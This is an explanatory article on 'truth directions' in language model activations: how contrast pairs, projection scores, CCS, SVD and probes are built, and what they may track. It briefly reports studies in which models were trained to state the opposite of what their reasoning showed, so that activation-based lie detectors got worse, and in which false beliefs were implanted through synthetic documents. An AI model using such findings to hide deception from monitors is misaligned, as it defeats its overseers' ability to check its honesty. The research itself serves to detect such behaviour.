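# Whether contrast-pair directions in language model activations track truth and what the model knows

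## What a truth direction is supposed to measure

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal vector space along which true and false statements separate. Researchers find one by feeding the model pairs of sentences, one true and one false, recording the vectors the model computes for each, and finding what differs consistently between the two sets. They can then use the direction to score any new sentence, and on simple factual sentences the score often separates true from false well. Researchers call it a truth direction because they fit it to true and false sentences, but the score might track truth itself, what the model has learned about the world, the answer the model is about to give, or something else that happened to correlate with truth in the sentences used.

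### From a sentence to a score

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "The Sun is a star." is about six tokens, including the full stop. The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for a token from its vector and those of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector in the residual stream for one token at one layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, each activation has 1,536 numbers.

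Most studies read the activation at the last token. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain why in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, using the sentence "The earth is round." Information flows only forward, so the vector for "The" contains nothing about the words after it, and only the vector at the end can draw on the whole sentence. If the model computes whether the sentence is true, the end is the natural place to look for the result. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reads the final token for the same reason.

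The sentences come in contrast pairs, each made of one true and one false text that differ as little as possible. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives the pair "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", which differ in a single content word. Both sentences end in the same token, the full stop, so their activations at that token can differ only through what the model has carried forward from "star" or "planet". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what the sentences share, such as the topic and the phrasing. Other researchers make the false text by inserting "not", or append "Yes" and "No" to the same question.

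A sentence's projection score is the dot product *h · v*, where *h* is the sentence's activation and *v* is a truth direction scaled to length one. The dot product is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Real vectors are long, but this example uses three invented numbers for each. Suppose *v* is (0.8, −0.6, 0), the activation of the star sentence is (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) and that of the planet sentence is (0.1, 0.3, −0.4). The scores are 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.60 for the star sentence and 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10 for the planet sentence, so the star sentence, which is true, lies further along the direction.

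A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit on activations while the model stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and usually converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights form a vector, so every linear probe contains a direction. The constant only sets the threshold between "false" and "true".

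That cut-off often shifts from one set of sentences to another, which is one reason many studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For example, if three true statements score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and three false ones score 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairings, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the direction separates the statements but tends to score the false ones higher.

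### Why read activations at all

A model's answers may not reflect what it knows, because training rewards outputs for something other than truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) give two cases in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat human misconceptions, and a model that learns to produce text people rate highly may produce errors that its raters cannot detect. Asking the model about its own beliefs has the same problem. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, such a question is another prompt, and the model need only respond in a way that fits its training. A readout from activations would be valuable if it stayed correct when the output was wrong.

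Burns and colleagues proposed such a readout, and most later work on truth directions responds to it. They answered each yes-no question both ways, recorded the activations for the two versions, and fitted a linear probe without labels for which version was right. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), requires only that the probe give the two versions confident probabilities that add up to one. They described the aim as discovering "what language models know, distinct from what they say". Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one label. They also tested the effect of putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this cut output accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

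A direction that only recorded the model's upcoming answer would have scored about 67%, and beating that by four points is weak evidence that what the model knows differs from what it says. The misleading-prompt result is more interesting, though it comes from the only model that the prefix seriously misled.

### Five readings of a high score

Suppose "The Sun is a star." gets a high score. Any of five properties could produce that score: the sentence is true, the model holds it true (in whatever sense a model holds things true), the model would give it as its answer if asked, people commonly say it, and its words are strongly associated, meaning that "star" often appears near "Sun" in text. Comparing it with "The Sun is a planet." doesn't show which property is responsible, because the first four clearly favour "star" and the last may well too.

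Other statements can distinguish the five properties. The table lists five statements, the kind of model each one concerns, and the expected, not measured, verdict for each property. For any two properties, at least one statement gets a "yes" for one and a "no" for the other.

| Statement and model | True | Held true by the model | Given as its answer | Commonly said | Words associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
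| "Humans use only ten percent of their brains." An assistant that has learned this is a myth | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| "Barack Obama was born in Chicago." A model that can recall Honolulu | no | no | no | no | yes |
| "Ye Rongguang was born in Wenzhou." A small model that never learned about this chess player | yes | no | no | no | no |
| "Cakes are usually baked at 450°F." A model trained on thousands of documents asserting it | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
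| "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." A model under instructions to answer wrongly | no | no | yes | no | no |

It is hard to rule out that a probe tracks common opinion instead of truth, because people write the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe learns to predict a statement's label, which matches its truth only where the labellers made no mistake. They list properties that would predict the labels about as well as truth on the datasets they used, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". The scientific facts in one of those datasets include the sentence that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. A probe for common belief could match the label on an item like that better than a probe for truth.

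There is more direct evidence about word association. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had models complete factual prompts and sorted the wrong completions by cause. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how far the predicted next word shifted. A large shift indicates that the error rests on a learned association, as when a model that has often met "Obama" near "Chicago" gives Chicago as his birthplace. A small shift indicates something closer to a guess. On LLaMA-3-8B, a last-token probe separated correct completions from guesses with an AUROC of 0.93, but from association-driven errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. The probes were trained on the model's own completions, not on contrast pairs, so the result may not apply to contrast-pair directions. It does show that a signal can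 seem to track truth on most errors but do much worse on those that rest on a strong association.

Holding a statement true and giving it as an answer are the two readings that matter most for the original purpose, and the hardest to pull apart, because the evidence for what a model holds true is mostly its answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) settles for a working definition. A model's "default belief" is what its ordinary assistant persona consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie, and a role-played answer that contradicts this counts as a lie. On that definition the two readings differ only when something pushes the answer away from its default. (Philosophers ask for more before they call an internal state a belief.)

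Slightly different interventions have given different results about what truth probes measure. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on synthetic documents that asserted falsehoods, including the 450°F claim about cakes. Standard truth probes then mostly scored the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except where the claim was blatantly absurd, so they were not tracking truth. This suggests that they tracked what the model had come to believe, but the same reversal appeared when a persuasive system prompt merely asserted the falsehood, and models in that condition often dropped the claim when challenged. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe after a model's first answer, froze it, and followed it through the rest of the conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. Cooney (2026), in *Did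 you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what their written reasoning showed them to believe. Every detector based on activations got sharply worse, which would not be expected if the detectors read belief cleanly.

Some researchers who use truth probes acknowledge that their probes may measure something else. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that "truth" is an idealised concept that its probes may not measure, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) says that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

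### Known facts, unknown facts and unanswerable questions

If a truth direction tracks what a model knows, it should work only on facts the model knows. Testing this requires a criterion for when a model knows a fact, and studies choose different ones. Vicidomini counts a fact as known if the model, given the start of a sentence and always choosing the most likely next token, produces the right ending within eight tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a know-rate of 32% by this test (64 of 200 facts from CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts). This is a lower bound, since a model may have stored a fact and still continue the sentence another way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* instead samples five answers to each question and discards the question if the assistant's answer is incorrect. Know-rates from different tests are therefore not comparable.

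A model can also recognise something without knowing facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish model family, found that models learn to recognise a name long before they have reliable facts about who or what it refers to.

Comparing true with false takes two statements about one fact, such as the two Sun sentences, while comparing known with unknown takes two facts. "The Sun is a star." and "Ye Rongguang was born in Wenzhou." are both true, but a small model may be able to produce only the first. If the model never learned where Ye was born, a direction that tracks what the model has learned should separate the Sun sentences but not "born in Wenzhou" from "born in Shanghai". If it separated those as well, plausibility or some cue in the wording would be the more likely explanation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) labels statements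 as true, false or neither, relative to what a given model has learned.

Studies can most easily confuse the contrast between true and false with the contrast between known and guessed when they use a model's own answers as data. Cheang and colleagues collected 8,787 wrong completions from LLaMA-3-8B, of which 7,381 (84%) were of the kind closer to guesses, whereas every correct completion counts as a known fact under their definition. A probe trained to separate right from wrong completions in such data could succeed in most cases by detecting guesses, without tracking truth at all. Contrast pairs avoid this problem because both members of a pair concern the same fact.

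Whether a question is answerable is a separate matter, which depends on the question and the text supplied with it. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) give the example of a passage that mentions that Norman architecture in England came before the Early Gothic, paired with a question about what came after the Early Gothic. The question is unanswerable by their definition because the passage does not contain the answer, even though a model may well have learned it in training. They subtracted the mean activation of answerable examples from that of unanswerable ones and scored new questions by projecting their activations onto this difference, the same arithmetic that yields a truth score. Adding the direction to the model's activations strongly enough made the model decline to answer in 96% of cases. A direction can therefore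 be easy to find and strongly affect output without representing truth or stored knowledge.

Unanswerability may not be a single property. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, distinguish questions that leave out a needed quantity, passages that leave out the answer, and questions to which nobody has the answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. Across six models, probes transferred between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information at AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97. Probes fitted on a set of questions nobody can answer reached about 0.995 on that set but only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets. This gap could reflect separate directions or differences in wording. A classifier that used only the words of the questions scored 0.94 on the nobody-knows set, and once the researchers removed the part of the activations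 that the wording could predict, transfer to the mathematics problems rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They leave open whether the directions are separate.

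## How a direction is computed from pairs of statements

Computing a truth direction takes five steps, each of which affects what the direction measures. Researchers write the pairs, choose which activation to read, subtract any constant difference between the two sides that is unrelated to truth, fit a direction to what remains, and decide which end counts as "true".

### Writing the pairs

Researchers use two main designs. One starts from a question with two possible answers and makes a separate text with each answer appended. Burns and colleagues, for example, took a review ("I loved this movie."), asked whether its sentiment was positive or negative, and made two texts, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". This design works on unlabelled questions because nobody needs to know which text is right. Burns and colleagues also worded the questions in each dataset in 8 to 13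 ways, because results can vary with phrasing.

The other design uses two statements, such as the star and planet sentences, and requires the writer to know which is true. Vicidomini makes the false sentence by swapping a content word instead of inserting "not", because negation moves the activation along a separate polarity direction, which would mix with any truth signal. Adding "not" would also shift every later token by one position, so less of what the sentences share would cancel in the subtraction.

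Negated statements can still be useful as additional fitting data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fitted some directions on statements about which country a city is in, together with their negations. The closely associated words "Paris" and "France" appear both in the true statement "Paris is in France" and in the false statement "Paris is not in France", so a direction fitted on both kinds of sentence is less likely to pick up association instead of truth.

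### Choosing the token and the layer

For the pair "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", a researcher could read the activations at the last word or at the full stop. The activations at the last word differ because "star" and "planet" are different words, whether or not the model has computed anything about the Sun. Both statements end with the same full stop, so reading the activations there avoids the difference that comes from reading at two different words.

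Vicidomini tested how much this matters in six models, using the same sentences with and without the final full stop. At the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything, the AUROC was exactly 0.500 with the full stop, because the two activations are identical, and averaged 0.534 without it. Vicidomini also compared the single direction with a full linear probe, which can use all the numbers in an activation. The probe's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.094 with the full stop but only 0.016 without it, when the gap was zero in one model and negative in another. Vicidomini concludes that without the full stop, the direction partly reflected the answer word, which occupies a single direction of its own, and that this made truth look one-dimensional.

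On its own, the embedding-layer result is weak evidence, because the excess over 0.500 is small and the models ranged from 0.480 to 0.549. The change in the gap matters more, because a punctuation mark was enough to change whether one direction seemed to capture everything a probe could read. Marks and Tegmark, who also read activations at the full stop, saw a related effect when they plotted the main directions of variation at the last word instead. The statements sometimes grouped by that word, with those ending in "China" together whether they were true or false.

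The best layer varies between models. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, but most later work uses a middle one. In Vicidomini's tests, truth was most readable after block 10 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and after block 20 of 32 in one of IBM's Granite models. Early layers are a poor choice. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared a general direction, which sorts both affirmative and negated statements correctly, with a polarity-dependent one, which sorts affirmative statements correctly but reverses negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.1. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more.

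Trying every layer and keeping the best one also inflates the score. Vicidomini estimated this inflation by randomly swapping the "true" and "false" labels within pairs and rerunning the whole procedure, including the search over 29 layers. On a set of 45 pairs, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 with these random labels and exceeded 0.664 in one run in twenty. A best-layer score of 0.6 on so few pairs is therefore no evidence of a truth signal.

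### Subtracting the difference between "yes" and "no"

Two texts made from one question differ in truth, but they also differ in that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no", and this difference in wording is probably much the larger. Burns and colleagues remove it by centring each side separately. If *x⁺* is the activation of a "yes" text, *x⁻* that of the matching "no" text, and *μ⁺* and *μ⁻* are the averages over all texts of each kind, the normalised activations are

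*x̃⁺ = x⁺ − μ⁺* and *x̃⁻ = x⁻ − μ⁻*.

This subtraction removes only the yes/no difference when "yes" is the right answer in about half the pairs. Suppose the difference within each pair is a fixed yes/no vector plus a truth vector *t*, which is added when "yes" is right and subtracted when "no" is right. If "yes" is right in a share *q* of the pairs, the average difference contains (2*q* − 1)*t*, so the subtraction also removes some of the truth signal unless *q* is one half. The remaining variance along *t* is proportional to 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 1 when *q* is one half, about 0.04 when *q* is 99%, and zero when every right answer is the same. Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing their datasets, which requires labels.

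Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unbalanced sets by asking a model whether proposed solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. When every solution in the fitting set was correct, directions found without labels performed much worse than those from a balanced set, as expected from the arithmetic. When every solution was wrong, they performed about as well or better, a result the researchers call surprising. The truth difference may vary in size from pair to pair, so that some of it remains after the subtraction, but that would not explain why the two cases had different results.

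### Fits that use the labels

The simplest fit is the difference of means. If *μ*_true is the average activation of the true statements and *μ*_false that of the false ones, the direction is

*v* = *μ*_true − *μ*_false.

Logistic regression instead looks for the direction that best predicts the labels. It gives a statement with activation *h* the probability

*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v · h* + *b*))

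of being true, and a computer adjusts *v* and the constant *b* to minimise the average of −log *p*(*h*) over the true statements and −log(1 − *p*(*h*)) over the false ones. Researchers often add a penalty on the length of *v*, because activations have so many numbers that the probe could otherwise fit accidents of a small dataset.

These two methods can give quite different directions, even when nothing in the data is misleading. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and false statements centre on (0, 0) while true statements centre on (2, 0), so the shift from false to true is (2, 0). Suppose also that sentences vary in formality, which moves activations along the diagonal (1, 1) with a variance of 2, and that each number has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. True and false statements are equally formal on average. Within each group, each number then has a variance of 2.1,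 and their covariance is 2.0.

The difference of means is (2, 0), so a statement's score is proportional to its first number, but formality also affects that number. The two groups' means differ by 2, and each group has a standard deviation of about 1.45, so the groups overlap a lot. If the variation is normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.84.

A better classifier corrects for the way the two numbers vary together. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard statistical method, does this by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix *Σ*:

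*v* = *Σ*⁻¹(*μ*_true − *μ*_false).

In the example, the inverse has 2.1/0.41 on its diagonal and −2.0/0.41 off it, and the result points along (2.1, −2.0). A statement at (*a*, *b*) therefore has a score of 2.1*a* − 2.0*b*. One unit of formality adds 1 to both numbers and changes the score by 0.1, whereas the shift from false to true changes it by 4.2. The AUROC rises to 0.999. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this same direction in an idealised case, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups.

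The separator classifies statements better than the difference of means, but it is worse for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), to a typical false statement moves it to the centre of the true group without changing its formality. Getting the same 4.2-point rise by moving along the separator, (2.1, −2.0), requires adding about (1.05, −1.00). That is close to adding the full truth shift and also making the sentence less formal by one unit, about 0.7 of a standard deviation.

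*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the difference of means a pattern and a linear probe a filter, following earlier work by Haufe and colleagues. The pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the filter is the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. In the paper's tests on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the direction was moved from the filter to the pattern. Those tests used images and aimed to specify a concept, so they are weak evidence of how well either direction would sort true statements from false ones.

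The two directions can be close in real models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by their cosine, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For compassion, the average cosine was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups overlapped more. In the two-number example it is 0.72. The paper's directions were for steering a model's behaviour, not for sorting statements, but the results fit what the example would suggest, that the choice of fit matters more when the groups overlap.

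*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared probes on true and false statements, and its results also fit the example. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (another method for finding a separating boundary) were the most accurate, and the difference of means was reasonably accurate. However, the separator keeps its advantage only if new statements vary in the same way as the fitting data. If formality moved the activations of a new set along a different diagonal, subtracting *b* could add noise instead of cancelling it. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the covariance correction only when they test on the dataset they fitted on, and use the plain difference of means on other datasets.

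Neither fit helps if the unwanted feature is correlated with truth. If the true statements had been one unit more formal on average, the difference of means would have been (3, 1), which mixes truth and formality. Contrast pairs are meant to prevent this. If both statements in each pair are equally formal, the true and false averages can't differ in formality.

### Fits that use only the pairs

Pairs also make it possible to find a direction without telling the fitting method which statement is true. If each pair differs mainly in truth, most of the differences between activations should lie along one line, pointing one way or the other. Vicidomini finds this line with a singular value decomposition (SVD). Each pair contributes one row, *d* = *h*_true − *h*_false, to a matrix *D*, which the SVD factors as

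*D = USVᵀ*.

The first column of *V*, the top singular vector *v*₁, is the unit vector *v* that maximizes the sum of the squared projections (*d · v*)² over all pairs.

Swapping the labels within any of the pairs leaves the singular vectors unchanged, apart from their arbitrary signs (Vicidomini's lemma). A swap replaces *d* with −*d*, but the singular vectors depend only on *DᵀD*, which is the sum of the products *ddᵀ*, and (−*d*)(−*d*)ᵀ equals *ddᵀ*. For example, if two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), *DᵀD* has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the top singular vector is (1, 0). Swapping the labels in the second pair changes its difference to (−3, 1) but leaves *DᵀD* the same. The same swap does change the difference of means, from (3, 0) to the perpendicular vector (0, 1).

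The lemma holds only if the researcher does not subtract the average difference first. Principal component analysis (PCA), a closely related method, normally includes this subtraction. In the example with the original labels, the average difference is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The top component is then (0, 1), which contains none of the truth signal. For yes/no pairs, the subtraction is useful because the average difference is mostly the difference between the words "yes" and "no". Whether to subtract it therefore depends on how the researcher wrote the pairs.

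Long difference vectors count for more in an SVD because their projections are squared. To check whether a few long ones determined the result, Vicidomini scaled all the differences to the same length and refit the direction. In the four models tested, the new direction had a cosine of 0.966 to 0.984 with the old one.

Ignoring the labels causes a problem when the pairs include both affirmative and negated statements. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements had a cosine of −0.415 with the one for negated statements, so the two point partly in opposite directions. A method that uses the labels adds the two and gets a direction that works for both kinds of statement. The SVD ignores the sign of each vector. For two unit vectors with a cosine of −0.415, the squared projections add up to 1.415 along their difference and only 0.585 along their sum, so the SVD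 selects the difference, which is the polarity direction. When Vicidomini fitted on mixed pairs, the top singular vector had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) also works without labels, but it fits probabilities. A computer adjusts a linear probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

(*p*(*x⁺*) − (1 − *p*(*x⁻*)))² + min{*p*(*x⁺*), *p*(*x⁻*)}².

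The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe trained on this term alone could assign 0.5 to every statement. The confidence term is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9, which would make both "yes" and "no" likely true, give 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

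The result can depend on where the optimisation starts, so Burns and colleagues run it from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a new question, they average *p*(*x⁺*) and 1 − *p*(*x⁻*) and choose "yes" if the result is above one half. Each answer therefore requires two activations, whereas a projection score can be computed for a single statement.

### How much the choice of fit matters

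The CCS loss seems to matter less than the pairs. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with two simpler methods that used the same normalised pairs. One was PCA on the differences *x̃⁺ − x̃⁻*. The other searched for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, by minimising

(variance of the scores below zero + variance of the scores at or above zero) / variance of all scores.

The cluster search is a version of LDA that needs no labels. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 70.1% for PCA and 70.2% for the cluster search. The two simpler methods reached more than 98% of CCS's accuracy, or about 95% of its gain over guessing. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS could sometimes do well with a single unlabelled pair, though these results varied widely between datasets.

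PCA and CCS have more in common than their formulas suggest, so their agreement is not quite independent evidence. For any direction, let *s⁺* and *s⁻* be the scores of the two members of a pair. PCA on the differences maximises

Var(*s⁺ − s⁻*) = Var(*s⁺*) + Var(*s⁻*) − 2Cov(*s⁺*, *s⁻*).

The two variances are large when scores lie far from zero, which the confidence term encourages. The covariance part is large when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs, which the consistency term encourages. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, credit this decomposition to Belrose and colleagues.

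Schouten and Bloem then tested which term of the CCS loss accounts for its accuracy. They fitted probes in Llama-2-7b with each term removed, on five datasets where CCS performs well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. The confidence term seems to do more than stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. They tried two other ways of preventing that, fixing the length of *v* and removing directions in which the fitting data do not vary, and neither restored the accuracy.

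Their explanation is that the confidence term pulls the probe toward directions in which activations vary a lot. Probabilities near 0 or 1 require large scores, which a direction of fixed length can produce only if activations vary enough along it. On a set of film reviews, probes fitted with the confidence term alone had an average cosine above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Some of this pull is useful, because along a direction where activations hardly vary, every probability is close to 0.5, so any two add up to about one regardless of what the statements say. But the pull also favours large variation unrelated to the contrast.

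They argue that a probe should be consistent relative to the variation along its direction. One of their methods finds the direction along which the product *s⁺s⁻*, summed over all pairs, is most negative. This keeps only the covariance part of the PCA formula. The direction is an eigenvector of a matrix, so it can be computed directly, without random starting points. This helps in practice because the accuracy of CCS on one dataset of sentence pairs ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 random starts.

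The comparison also limits the claim that the pairs matter more than the fitting method. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the answer word, PCA and CCS were usually close. At the full stop, PCA fell to 56%, 51% and 53% on three datasets where CCS had median accuracies of 92%, 98% and 93%, and their eigenvector method scored 93%, 99% and 93%. The differences still contained truth, but something else varied more. Truth appeared in the second principal component on two of the datasets, with accuracies of 97% and 92%, and in the fourth on the other, with 94%. Using the full stop therefore keeps the answer word out of the measurement, but truth may no longer be the largest difference there, and the fitting method then matters a good deal.

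Even a good fitting method can find the wrong contrast. In one of the nine datasets, the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another, and the top eigenvector did no better than guessing. When Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores, they found that this eigenvector separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second eigenvector predicted the right answer 70% of the time. The eigenvalues were a hint of the problem, since two stood out where a clean set of pairs should have one. But eigenvalues only show how many contrasts the pairs contain, so someone still has to check which contrast is truth.

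### Fixing the sign, and where labels enter

Methods that use only the pairs find a line but don't determine which end corresponds to true statements. If *v* fits, −*v* fits equally well, and the CCS loss has the same ambiguity. Burns and colleagues score both orientations on the test questions and report the better one, and Canavan and colleagues do the same with AUROC. Choosing the orientation this way uses only one bit of information, but it means that no reported result can fall below chance. A direction unrelated to truth will usually score slightly above 50% on a small test set.

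Burns and colleagues also describe a way to determine the direction's sign without labels. If a probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The side where the joined statement falls is therefore the false side. This assumes that the model handles "and" correctly and that the direction measures truth. They suggest the method as possible in principle, but use labels in their own evaluation.

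Vicidomini distinguishes three places where supervision can enter: writing the pairs, fitting the direction, and orienting and evaluating it. By the lemma, fitting a direction with an SVD of statement pairs requires no labels, but writing the pairs still requires knowing the facts, and choosing the direction's sign still requires labels. Vicidomini therefore calls the direction "label-free up to sign" given the pairs, rather than unsupervised. The choice of layer belongs on this list too, because the method uses the layer with the highest AUROC on the training pairs, and computing AUROC requires labels. The table shows where four studies used knowledge of which texts were true, apart from the final evaluation.

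| Study and method | Writing the pairs or statements | Choosing the layer | Fitting | Fixing the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, CCS | Only to balance the datasets | No, last layer by default | No | Yes, the better test accuracy |
| Canavan and colleagues, CCS and PCA | Only to set the mix of right and wrong solutions | Yes, the layer where CCS did best on the mathematics problems | No | Yes, the higher AUROC |
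| Vicidomini, SVD | Yes | Yes, the highest AUROC on training pairs | No | Yes, from training pairs |
| Marks and Tegmark, difference of means | Yes | Yes, by swapping activations between a true and a false prompt | Yes | Yes, it follows from the labels |

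## What mathematical arguments establish

Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find truth because few other features should give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. If so, a probe with a low CCS loss probably tracks what the model knows. Later mathematical work undercut this reasoning, and some of that work also offers an explanation of why a model would contain a truth direction.

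### Any classification can have zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Let *h* be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question *q*. The rule need not have anything to do with the answers. For example, *h*(*q*) could be 1 if the question has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number. With *x⁺* for the question followed by "yes" and *x⁻* for the question followed by "no", define a probe by

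*p*(*x⁺*) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x⁻*) = 1 − *h*(*q*).

The consistency term is then (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0. The confidence term, min{*h*, 1 − *h*}², is also zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. The probe's answer is the average of *p*(*x⁺*) and 1 − *p*(*x⁻*), which is *h*(*q*). So the probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question depends only on the question's word count.

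"Are cats mammals?" has three words, so *h* is 0 and the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0 and "no" a probability of 1. The loss is (0 − (1 − 1))² + min{0, 1}² = 0, even though the probe's answer is wrong. A probe that tracked truth would give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0, and its loss would also be 0. A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 give a loss of only 0.000001. Twenty questions can be classified in more than a million ways, all with the same loss.

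A second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. For any probe, replacing both probabilities *p* with 1 − *p* on any chosen set of questions changes its answers to them but leaves the loss the same. This requires a small correction to the loss, because the original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues instead take the minimum over *p*(*x⁺*), *p*(*x⁻*), 1 − *p*(*x⁺*) and 1 − *p*(*x⁻*). Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 then give a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and so do 0.1 and 0.8.

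### What a linear probe can express

The theorems allow probes of any form, but CCS uses a linear one. The word-counting probe has to read the word count from an activation and reverse its output when the text ends in "no", which a linear probe may be unable to do. Farquhar and colleagues accept that they proved only that such probes exist, not that CCS can express or learn them.

The restriction to linear probes does exclude some features. Suppose an even word count adds the same vector to both activations in a pair. A probe along that vector gives both texts the same score, and two probabilities of 0.99 have a consistency loss of 0.98², or about 0.96. To get a low loss, a feature must push the "yes" text one way and the "no" text the other. Let *m* be +1 for an even word count and −1 for an odd one, and let *a* be +1 if "yes" is the right answer and −1 if "no" is. A simple model of the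 centred activations is

*x̃⁺* = *c* + *mu* + (*mw* + *at*) and *x̃⁻* = *c* + *mu* − (*mw* + *at*),

where *c* is everything else the two texts share, *u* is the part of the word-count signal that is the same in both, *w* is the part that reverses, and *t* is the truth vector. The difference between them is 2(*mw* + *at*), so *u* drops out. If word count is unrelated to the answers, both are balanced, and *w* and *t* are perpendicular, then the top principal component of the differences is whichever of *w* and *t* is longer. Nothing in the method favours *t*.

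Only experiments can show whether real models contain vectors like *w*. A reader raised this question in the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' online summary. A member of the team replied that unpublished plots of activations did show such a reversing component, but said it was speculation that such components are common. The team also planted irrelevant features in prompts, and their linear probes recovered them, as a later section describes.

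A linear probe is also much less constrained when there are few pairs. Each score a probe must produce is one linear equation in its weights, so with 1,536 numbers per activation, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe can satisfy 1,536 independent equations. That is enough for 769 pairs, since centring makes two of their 1,538 equations redundant. Unless the activations have further dependencies, then for any classification of those pairs except all "yes" or all "no", which centring rules out, some linear probe produces it with a loss as close to zero as desired. A low loss on a few hundred pairs is therefore no evidence of a truth signal. Linearity constrains the probe only on new questions, where it does well only if the activations carry the feature in a regular way.

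Farquhar and colleagues conclude that any case for CCS has to be empirical, because the loss does not determine which feature the probe finds. They also think the burden of proof lies with the method's defenders, since nobody has shown that linear probes should find knowledge rather than many other things. Adding more consistency requirements may not help much, because representing what various people believe would help a model predict human text, and the beliefs of a coherent person would satisfy those requirements too. Burns had suggested that there might be few enough truth-like features for researchers to check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, though they say they have no solid evidence for this.

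Labels remove most of this freedom. A supervised probe has to match the labels on its training examples, so it can only track truth or another property that agrees with truth on all of those examples (label aliasing).

### Why PCA favours consistency

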